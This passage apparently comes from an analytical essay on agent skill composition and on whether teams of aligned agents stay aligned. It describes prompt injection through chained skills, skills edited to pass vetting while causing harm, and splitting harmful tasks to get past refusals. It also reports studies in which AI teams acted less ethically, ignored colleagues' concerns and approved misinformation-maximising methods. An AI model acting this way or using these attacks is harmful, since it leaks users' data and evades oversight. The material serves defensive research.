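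A violation of a safety property happens at a definite point in a run. The rule becomes valid for these properties if each contract requires its guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption, as Abadi and Lamport require in *Conjoining Specifications*. Suppose the arm starts close to the body and the base starts at rest. If the arm has stayed close up to step $n$, the base must accelerate gently up to step $n+1$, and if the base has accelerated gently up to step $n$, the arm must stay close up to step $n+1$. Both guarantees hold at the start, and whenever both have held up to one step they hold at the next, so by induction neither ever fails.

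The extra step breaks the circularity. Without it, the arm could swing out at the same moment as the base lurches forward, and both would still satisfy their contracts, because each one's failure would make the other's assumption false at that moment.

This induction doesn't help the two robots at the door, because "eventually" doesn't specify a step by which either must move. In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan extended circular reasoning to such promises and used it to verify a processor design that executes instructions out of order. A simpler solution for the robots is to have one go first whatever the other does, which removes the circular dependency.

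The induction also does not cover secrecy. McLean notes that Abadi and Lamport's principle applies to properties of single runs, so an engineer who wants non-interference for the whole system needs a separate result, such as the theorem about restrictiveness.

In *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*, Lamport later argued against the widespread use of such methods. His objection is strongest when one team has a full description of the system, because the team can then look for an invariant of the whole system without inventing assumptions for each part. It is weaker when different companies supply the parts, or when an agent chooses its skills only after a request arrives, because nobody then has a description of the whole system when the parts need checking.

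## Agent skills that are safe alone and unsafe together

A user may install a spreadsheet skill from one author and a messaging skill from another, though nobody has checked the two together. The agent decides which skills to run, and in what order, only when a request arrives. Both skills run in the same session, so whatever the first reads enters the agent's conversation or a shared folder, and the agent can pass it to the second. The payroll leak described earlier could happen this way.

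*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that a skill draws on the authority the agent already has. Installing a skill often makes certain uses of that authority easier or more likely without adding to it. A skill's file may list the tools it needs, but in at least one major agent this list only removes the confirmation prompts for those tools and leaves every other tool available. A skill that lists only file reading can therefore still lead the agent to use the network.

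### Counting risky pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a system called SkillReact to find out how common risky combinations are, and ran it on 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Its scanner searches each skill's code and instructions for text that indicates what the skill can do, then assigns it up to eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network, starting programs or using credentials. The system then compares them with ten forbidden patterns. Seven combine two capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, and the others combine three.

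A skill counts as safe if its own capabilities match none of the ten patterns. This test looks only at capabilities, so it passes a skill that only writes files, even if it overwrites the user's work, and fails a harmless skill that reads a file and looks something up online. 869 skills failed and 651 passed. The 651 that passed form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of these (22.25%), the combined capabilities match at least one pattern. Most of the flagged pairs combine reading files with sending data.

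Wang and colleagues treat the 22.25% as an upper bound. The scanner is designed to miss little, so it raises many false alarms. For example, the phrase "no API keys needed" can lead it to label a skill as using credentials. Even when both skills are labeled correctly, there may be no plausible task in which their capabilities combine to do harm.

They therefore audited a sample of 200 flags, 20 for each pattern. Two language models judged each flag, then a person who could see both verdicts made the final decision. The person upheld 39 flags. Weighted by how often each pattern occurs, the share upheld is 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

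The 18.2% applies to flags, and a pair can have several. The 47,075 flagged pairs carry 78,878 flags, so about 14,400 flags should be valid. Each risky pair has at least one valid flag, so at most about 14,400 pairs, or 6.8% of the total, are risky on this estimate. If the same 18.2% applies to flagged pairs, about 4% of all pairs are risky. The audit also relied on one person, who agreed with the models in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. A second person who couldn't see the models' verdicts would make the estimate more convincing.

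The ceiling isn't strict, either, because the count leaves out harms outside the ten patterns. It also leaves out every pair that includes a skill the scanner wrongly failed, since that skill is removed from the pool.

### Whether the skills cause the harm

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on a dangerous combination. They showed each model the text of two skills and asked it outright to do something harmful that matched what the skills could do together. Some models complied every time, one usually stopped partway, and others always or usually refused.

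As a control, they gave six models the same harmful request three times each and changed only the installed skills:

| Skills installed | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills. If the risky pair had caused them to comply, the last row should have the highest number, so the request and the model's own disposition explain the result better than the pair does. Six models and 18 answers per row are too few to show that skills make a model safer. The models in this control also had no tools, so it measured only their willingness to comply, not what they could have done.

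A larger limitation is that the request was openly harmful. The main worry about combined skills is that an agent will do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. Researchers who test ordinary requests still need to know what the agent would do without the skills. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) measured this baseline on tasks that have a harmless goal but touch on security. With no skills installed, agents sometimes completed the tasks unsafely, at rates that varied considerably between models.

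### Passing on targets, trust and permission

Skills can also influence each other through the information they give the agent. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a path, a sequence of skills that the agent runs, as the probability that the agent follows the path multiplied by the probability that harm results if it does. If an agent follows a path in 10% of tasks and 30% of those runs end in harm, the path's risk is 3%. The paper's benchmark, SCR-Bench, runs agents in a simulated environment and counts harm only when something in that environment changes.

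In one group of 150 cases, the first skill finds a target, such as a device, and the second can change it. Given both skills and neutral instructions, agents caused harm in 33.6% of runs on average, ranging from 0% to 91.5% depending on the model. With only one skill, the average was 0% or 1.4%, depending on which skill they had. These averages are low partly because a run counts as harmful only if the agent changes the target that the first skill found.

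In another group, the agent receives a request to install something harmful. The average installation rate was 1.1% when the request came alone and 83.9% when a security-review skill had endorsed it first. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence, because both conditions include the installation request and only the endorsement changes.

In the remaining cases, the agent must approve or reject a risky request. Agents approved 15.7% of requests after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after reading related background, and 34.0% after an advisory skill had given a favourable but non-binding assessment. Xie and colleagues highlight the rise to 27.0%, but that condition doesn't specify any chain of skills, so the rise mainly shows the effect of background information. The advisory skill accounts for at most the further 7 percentage points.

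SkillReact's scanner would miss both the endorsement and the advice. A skill that only writes a favourable review needs no dangerous capability.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that risk grows quickly with longer chains. If $N$ paths have an average risk of $\bar r$, they approximate the chance that at least one causes harm as

$$1-(1-\bar r)^N.$$

Twenty skills form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. With an average risk of 0.01% per path, the formula gives 3.7% for pairs and 49.5% for triples. But it assumes the average risk stays the same as the number of paths grows. An agent runs only a few skills in each task, so when there are more possible paths, it should be less likely to follow any particular one. The formula is therefore less useful for forecasting than for showing why longer chains should be examined.

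### Pairs chosen for a particular harm

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) first chose eight harmful outcomes, such as leaking credentials or destroying files, then searched 4,000 public skills for pairs that together had the functions needed to cause them. Three vetting tools each passed about 98% of the selected skills. The researchers then ran 70 pairs for each outcome in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems, and counted a success only if the harmful effect occurred.

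With prompts that described only a harmless task, the complementary pairs caused the chosen harm 17.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for pairs chosen because their topics were related to the harm and 3.1% for random pairs. The choice of skills thus changed the rate more than fivefold. This suggests that skills matter much more when nobody asks for the harm than they did in SkillReact's control. A run with no skills would have made the comparison stronger.

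Zhou and colleagues also edited the instructions of both skills so they worked better together. This raised the rate to 52.3%, and the vetting tools still passed 92% to 97% of the resulting skills. Someone who controls two skills can therefore make the pair far more dangerous while each skill still looks ordinary.

### What each study counts as risk

| Study | Safe alone | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
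| SkillReact | The skill's capabilities match no forbidden pattern | The pair's combined capabilities match one |
| SCR-Bench | The skill causes little or no harm by itself in the test | The agent follows a path that ends in a harmful change |
| *Runaway Reaction* | The skill passes vetting and doesn't cause the chosen harm by itself | The chosen harm occurs when both skills run |

All three studies found that checks on single skills can miss harm that arises from a combination, and that the outcome depends heavily on the model. These findings go further than Spera's theorem, which proves that such combinations are possible but not that real skills form them. The studies' percentages aren't comparable because SkillReact counts pairs that have what is needed to cause harm, SCR-Bench uses cases designed to interact, and *Runaway Reaction* selects pairs that look likely to cause harm. None of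 the studies estimates how often an ordinary user comes to harm.

Searches with stricter criteria find far fewer cases. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that each skill's output can reach the next skill and that the final action exceeds what the user authorised. Among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, the researchers confirmed two unsafe combinations. One combines a skill that searches old conversations with one that posts to Slack. Text planted in an old conversation could lead the agent to send messages the user never authorised, which happened in 2 of 12 runs with one model and 7 of 12 with another.

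Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, found 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean. When they planted text in material that the first skill in a chain reads, the chains worked 79.2% of the time, averaged over nine combinations of model and agent software. When they removed the skill that sent data out and repeated the test, the agent refused to send anything, which is direct evidence of that skill's causal role, though from only one case.

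Whether these skills count as safe alone depends on which scanner checks them. A different scanner flagged at least one skill in 522 of the 612 chains. Only 84 chains consisted entirely of skills that it also rated safe.

### Checking the whole set at installation

The most direct remedy is to check each new skill against those already installed. Wang and colleagues propose a program that pools the capabilities of all the skills and reacts if the new one completes a forbidden pattern. The check takes less than a millisecond, but it reports only patterns that the installed set didn't already match, which is a serious gap. About 57% of the skills in their collection match a pattern by themselves, so five picked at random would have a 98.6% chance of including at least one that does. After a user has accepted one skill that reads files and sends data, the program gives no further warning about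 that pattern, even if later skills add new ways to leak data. A second mode lists the risky pairs, but if about four in five flags are false alarms, users may stop reading them.

More careful checks do better on benchmarks. The scanner that Gandhi and colleagues built detected 665 of 668 risky sets adapted from SCR-Bench and wrongly flagged 9 of 657 harmless ones. It relies on a language model to suggest links between skills, and without those suggestions it detected only about 55% of the risky sets in a smaller test. It also can't check code that a skill downloads later, and Gandhi and colleagues haven't tested it against skills written to mislead it.

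KnotScryer, the system Li and colleagues used, looks only for cases where the agent itself can pass one skill's output to another, so it misses skills that interact through shared files. It reported 13 chains among 1,062 popular skills. This took 98 seconds, not counting the time to describe each skill and audit the results with a language model. A simpler method that matched risk labels reported 829,462 links. Li and colleagues tested 500 of these at random, and at least 8 worked in each agent program they tried. That suggests there are thousands of usable links among the popular skills, so KnotScryer probably misses nearly all of them.

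Checking pairs can also miss risks that need three skills. Simon Willison, a software developer, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Suppose a company allows any two of these but not all three. One skill reads private files, another reads web pages and a third sends messages. Every pair is acceptable:

- With the file and web skills, a malicious page can influence the agent, but the agent can't send the files anywhere.
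- With the file and message skills, the agent can send files, but no malicious page can tell it to.
- With the web and message skills, the agent has nothing private to send.

With all three skills installed, the agent could follow instructions on a malicious page and send the private files to a stranger, but a program that checks only pairs of skills would approve the set.

SkillReact can't detect a risk of this kind because each of its three-capability patterns contains a forbidden pair. For example, it forbids reading files and sending data whether or not the agent also sees untrusted content. Any group of skills that matches a pattern therefore includes one or two skills that already match one, so checking skills singly and in pairs is enough for SkillReact's list. But that list is too strict for much ordinary work. Testing every group of three among the 651 skills would take about 46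 million checks. A program that serves one user can instead pool all the installed skills and check them together once, provided somebody has written the three-part rule.

### Isolating skills

A developer can also run each skill in its own sandbox, so that the file skill has no network access and the messaging skill has no file access. This stops a faulty script from doing more than its job requires, but the agent can still copy text from the file skill's output and pass it to the messaging skill, since both skills stay within what their sandboxes allow.

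*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the corresponding guarantee that if each of two skills stays within its permitted capabilities, their combination stays within the two sets of capabilities taken together. In the payroll example, the combined set includes both reading and sending, so the guarantee doesn't rule out what the company wants to prevent.

Sandboxes also have to cover every route by which a skill can act. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that protection is incomplete if a skill can reach an unrestricted command line, a helper tool outside the sandbox or an unfiltered channel. Putting the whole agent in one sandbox closes most of these gaps, but the skills can still exchange data inside it. Some users may have no isolation at all. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, users have to turn on file and network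 isolation themselves, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

To prevent the agent from carrying data from one skill to another, a developer would also have to keep the skills' conversations separate. That would make the agent much less useful, because many ordinary tasks, such as emailing a summary of a spreadsheet, require one skill to use another's output.

### Enforcing limits at run time

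Central enforcement lets skills work together but checks each action before it happens. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes a program between the agent and its tools that gives each piece of data a set of permitted uses. When the agent combines data, the result keeps only the uses that all the sources allow. Suppose payroll figures may be shown on the user's screen but not sent outside the company, while a public price list may be used in both ways. A report based on both sources then has the same restrictions as the payroll figures. The program blocks destinations it doesn't recognise, and a signed token can permit a single exception.

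This is a central version of the data labels described earlier. The system's main theorem guarantees that combined data never gains a permitted use that its sources lacked. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions of tools and data are correct, and *ChainCaps* identifies the quality of these descriptions as the main obstacle in practice. The system also doesn't track information that passes through the model's hidden state. For example, an agent that has read the payroll might recommend a smaller budget for reasons it never writes down, and the recommendation could reveal something about salaries without carrying the payroll's label.

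*AgentCap* (2026) limits permissions by action, resource, purpose, duration and budget, and can make two permissions mutually exclusive. With GPT-5.4, it reduced successful attacks to zero on two benchmarks. But those benchmarks test whether planted text can take control of an agent, which is only one way that skills can combine badly. *AGATE* (2026) checks authorisation and the origin of data without using a language model to decide, so persuasive wording alone can't make the check approve an action. How much it can block depends on the software that runs the agent.

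Partial enforcement gives uneven protection. In tests by Li and colleagues, one of the three agent programs routed relevant skill calls through a gateway and blocked some network requests. Its average attack rate was 71.7%, compared with 80.0% and 86.0% for the other two, but with one of the three models, its rate was the highest of the three programs.

Robots can use the same design. In *AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), engineers install skills as modules, while a separate layer enforces the robot's limits. The layer is built to block any action that breaks one of its written rules, so it blocked every forbidden action in simulation. A layer like this could limit the combined force of two arms, but only if an engineer has written a rule for the total.

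When no rule can settle whether an action is acceptable, the system has to ask a person. *SkillGuard* (2026) combines default rules and each skill's declared permissions with approvals from the user. Approvals take the user's time and attention, so it matters which actions need them. For the Slack combination, Gandhi and colleagues recommended a different messaging skill whose tool has its own permission setting. The user can then approve each Slack message without having to approve every command the agent runs. Instructing the agent to ask first is a weaker safeguard, since planted text may lead it to skip this step.

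## Whether a system of aligned agents is aligned

Rules enforced at run time block only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. Developers therefore also work on building agents that try to do what people want, and so avoid harm without a complete list of forbidden actions. In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an agent as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later called this "intent alignment", including in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan.

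The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. An aligned assistant may buy apples for someone who prefers oranges, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. A group of aligned agents can therefore do harm by mistake, and it might also pursue an aim that none of its members has.

### Iterated amplification

Some tasks are too large for one person to do or even judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification to train an agent for such tasks. A trusted person, $H$, splits the question into subquestions, such as what each design costs and which passengers it serves badly. Copies of an agent, $X$, answer the subquestions, and $H$ combines the answers. Developers then train $X$ to give these combined answers directly,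 and the cycle repeats with the improved $X$.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only easy questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then give $X$ the easy parts of harder questions. If $H$ always asks three subquestions, $X$ imitates one person after the first round, the equivalent of 4 people after the second and 29,524 after the tenth. The method needs no separate measure of a good answer, because $H$ expresses the goal through how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines the answers. It assumes that a person coordinating several copies of $X$ can do at least slightly better than one copy.

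Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, a table maps each of 64 items to another item, and $X$ must work out which item you reach from a given start after, say, 40 steps. The team can ask which item you reach after 20 steps, then which you reach from there after 20 more. $X$ learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a network trained on the correct answers. It needed at most 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the other network needed tens of millions of solved questions.

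A hand-written algorithm stood in for $H$, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people can split real questions. Errors also built up, because the team needed several right answers from $X$ to answer one harder question, and $X$ was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated.

### Why alignment might survive

The argument that the final agent is aligned has four premises:

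1. Each agent is aligned on the questions it sees.
2. Splitting a question keeps what matters about it.
3. Combining the answers adds no harmful aim.
4. Training copies the team faithfully.

The conclusion follows by induction. The first team is in effect a trusted person working alone. If the copies of $X$ are aligned in one round and the splitting and combining don't introduce misalignment, the team is aligned, and faithful training then produces an aligned $X$ for the next round.

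The first premise alone is demanding, because subquestions may look nothing like what users ask. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions have to include every kind of subquestion that comes up, which is the coverage problem again. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that an imitation of a good person would stay good as a tiny part of an enormous organisation. His objections to the other premises are more fundamental, and Christiano replied to them point by point.

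### Agents that see only a small piece

Yudkowsky called such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese text. The room as a whole gives sensible replies, but the person doesn't understand them. An agent in such an organisation can likewise apply its good intentions only to what it understands.

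Yudkowsky imagines a group whose members each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra. Together they somehow invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. No member understands the method, so none can tell whether the group is using it for good or ill.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. The proposal relies on a narrower claim, that misalignment comes from processes that search hard for the wrong thing. Developers would start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without creating one, and repeat. Yudkowsky thought this could fail because a big enough group of agents might amount to a search for answers that its members approve of, and a search much smarter than the members would find answers that fool them. Christiano accepted that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned search. He thought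 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break thinking into parts, and that experiments could help settle the question.

The reply makes the third premise more precise but does not establish it. To use the premise, a developer would need a test for whether a particular way of combining agents creates a harmful search, and neither of them offered one.

### Experiments on splitting questions

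In late 2018, researchers had programmers work on problems in relay, ten minutes each, with only the notes and code left by the people before them. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that the groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant remembered receiving ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. Work went best when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The project's lead thought the experiment settled little about splitting up problems in general, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could explain the failures.

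Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. The arguments made claims about film reviews and supported them with quotations. A claim counted as true only if the judges accepted every step. Across 49 claims, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument had a further layer of subclaims. Ought chose the scoring settings separately for each version after seeing the data. With other settings, the 69% fell to 59% or 55%, so the improvement from adding subclaims depends on the settings chosen.

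The errors are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which seem to support the claim, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues to this were scattered too widely through the review for a short quotation to convey them. Each judge answered sensibly, but the group got it wrong because the split had removed those clues.

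Language models have the same difficulty when they do the splitting. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had a model answer each subquestion separately, which made its written reasoning a better guide to how it had reached its answer. But the model sometimes wrote subquestions that left out the context needed to understand them.

A system's answers also depend on what its agents pass to each other. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested four copies of a model that each held some of the decisive facts, while the facts they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. When the copies voted, most chose the wrong answer. When they passed on their evidence instead, they were right 95.9% of the time, more often than a single agent with all the facts and the same budget. Splitting a question among agents can therefore work well if they share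 their evidence as well as their conclusions.

### Votes and shared flaws

Splitting a question among more agents also creates more chances for a mistake, as adding skills to a chain does. Christiano's remedy was to have several agents do each job and vote. If three independent agents each err 1% of the time, at least two err together with probability

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003,$$

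or 0.03%. Ten such votes in a row go wrong only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ten single agents in a row.

Agents that share a flaw gain nothing from voting on the questions where the flaw matters. Suppose that 0.5% of questions fool all three agents, and that their remaining errors are independent. Each agent still errs 1% of the time, but the majority now errs 0.51% of the time, 17 times as often as before. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

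$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' votes. With a correlation of 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 2. With perfect correlation, any number is worth one.

Real models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among those from the same developer, so a vote among better models won't necessarily be more accurate. Iterated amplification uses copies of one agent, so a flaw in that agent's aims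 would be in every copy.

Voting can nevertheless make a long task very reliable when the errors are mostly random slips. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. Each agent call chose one move, and the system kept asking until one answer led by $k$ votes. If a call is right with probability $p$ and all its errors go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

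$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of getting every move right, and a lead of four gives 99%. The system finished without a mistake. It also threw away badly formatted answers, because they tend to signal errors that other calls might repeat.

This is impressive evidence about reliability, but the puzzle doesn't test the hard premises. Meyerson and colleagues split the task into steps in advance, and the rules determine which move is right. They also require that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. On a step where a model usually chooses wrongly, taking more votes makes the wrong choice more certain.

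A group of models can be safer if it is allowed to give no answer. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a method that draws its output from the overlap between the models' answers and abstains when the overlap is too small. Its safety guarantee holds even if an adversary controls some of the models, provided that more than half are good. The guarantee would not apply if most of the models shared a flaw.

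### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky thought the most promising part of the proposal was that an exact imitation of a good person would be as good as that person. Ordinary training lacks this advantage because it is much harder to check that a program does only what is wanted than to check that it does the task. For example, if a developer rewards programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, the winning program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that it emits phone signals, and a test of cube-solving would not detect this.

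Imitating a person inexactly may bring the problem back. If the standard is that people can't tell the copy from the original, the copy may have any bad property that people can't detect. Exact imitation would take a very powerful AI, since it would need all of the person's abilities, and developers would need to trust that AI first.

Christiano also considered perfect imitation implausible and proposed two other safeguards. A smarter overseer with access to the agent's internal workings would look for hidden side effects, and developers would search for situations in which the agent behaves badly. Christiano called both problems hard and said that proving either impossible to solve would be close to fatal for the approach. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person working with copies of the model is the overseer and inspects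 the model as it trains.

Language models have since weakened part of this objection. They imitate human writing inexactly, yet they do useful work, and their output mostly matches ordinary judgements about right and wrong. That doesn't rule out hidden aims that appear only in unusual situations, which was Yudkowsky's main concern.

### Teams of well-behaved models

The most direct evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave the same jobs to a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of copies with different roles. In ten jobs, a consultancy had to advise a client on a problem that a real company had allegedly solved by breaking the law. One client was a bank that wanted higher profits, and the real company had paid a \$355 million settlement over discriminatory lending. In the other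 two jobs, a team wrote software to recommend news or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

On average, the teams served the business goal better but followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude less closely. In the consultancy jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often, but among proposals that completed the task, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

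The transcripts suggest that failures arose both from dividing the work among agents and from combining it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics, whereas agents working alone always did. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The colleague approved it despite having written a more balanced method itself.

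A team of agents can be much less cautious than any of its members if it can proceed without the ones that refuse. If each of ten agents independently refuses a harmful job 90% of the time, at least one accepts it 65% of the time, so a team that needs only one willing member will usually do the job. If a single refusal is enough to stop the team, it will almost never do the job.

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed the ethics gap between single agents and teams in some tasks. The gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consultancy jobs, and it nearly vanished in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because the newer model improved single agents and teams equally. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, and one scored low even when working alone. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current teams.

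Other studies find that groups change how models behave, but they measure different things. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), identical agents repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing everyone else's. A group that would settle on one opinion if it started evenly split settled on the other if enough members held it at the start. "Misaligned" here means only that the group departs from its own default. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) had models play repeated games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. Their behaviour got worse as they played, and repeating their original instructions made it even worse, which suggests that an agent aligned at the start may not stay aligned.

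Safety instructions can also affect a group of agents differently than a single agent. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) ran 1,584 group simulations in 16 languages and found that the instructions reduced harmful group behaviour in eight languages and increased it in the other eight. The increase in Japanese occurred with only one of the models tested.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews, including the one on teams, established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies therefore don't refute the argument for iterated amplification, which assumes aligned agents. Developers are more likely to rely on a weaker assumption, that models which behave well alone will behave well together, and the studies do count against that. People can also deliberately exploit well-behaved models by splitting a harmful task into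 parts that each look harmless.

### Writing a contract for alignment

The door skill's contract specifies that the door ends up open, which a sensor can check. A contract for alignment would have to guarantee what an agent is trying to do. Suppose one agent gives honest reports because its user wants them, and another because honest reports earn approval. They behave identically until a false report would earn more approval. Tests that never create that situation can't distinguish them, and a proof would need a mathematical definition of "trying". Christiano called the definition of alignment extremely imprecise for this reason. A system may also pursue a different goal from the one that shaped it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people aim at other things.

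The other half of the definition, what the person wants, is no easier to specify. In a chain of skills, an engineer can check that one skill's exit states satisfy the next skill's entry condition. When one agent hands work to another, it must also convey the purpose of the work and its unstated limits. Anyone who could list all those limits could enforce them directly and would have much less need for aligned agents.

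Engineers can write contracts for some of the behaviour they want. One might require a manager agent to copy the client's legal limits into every subtask. Another might require the job to stop when any agent refuses, until a person has reviewed the refusal. Both rules address failures that Shen and colleagues saw in their transcripts, and engineers could check the logs to see whether the team had followed them. Adding reviewers alone did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments, so engineers would still need to test the whole team's work.
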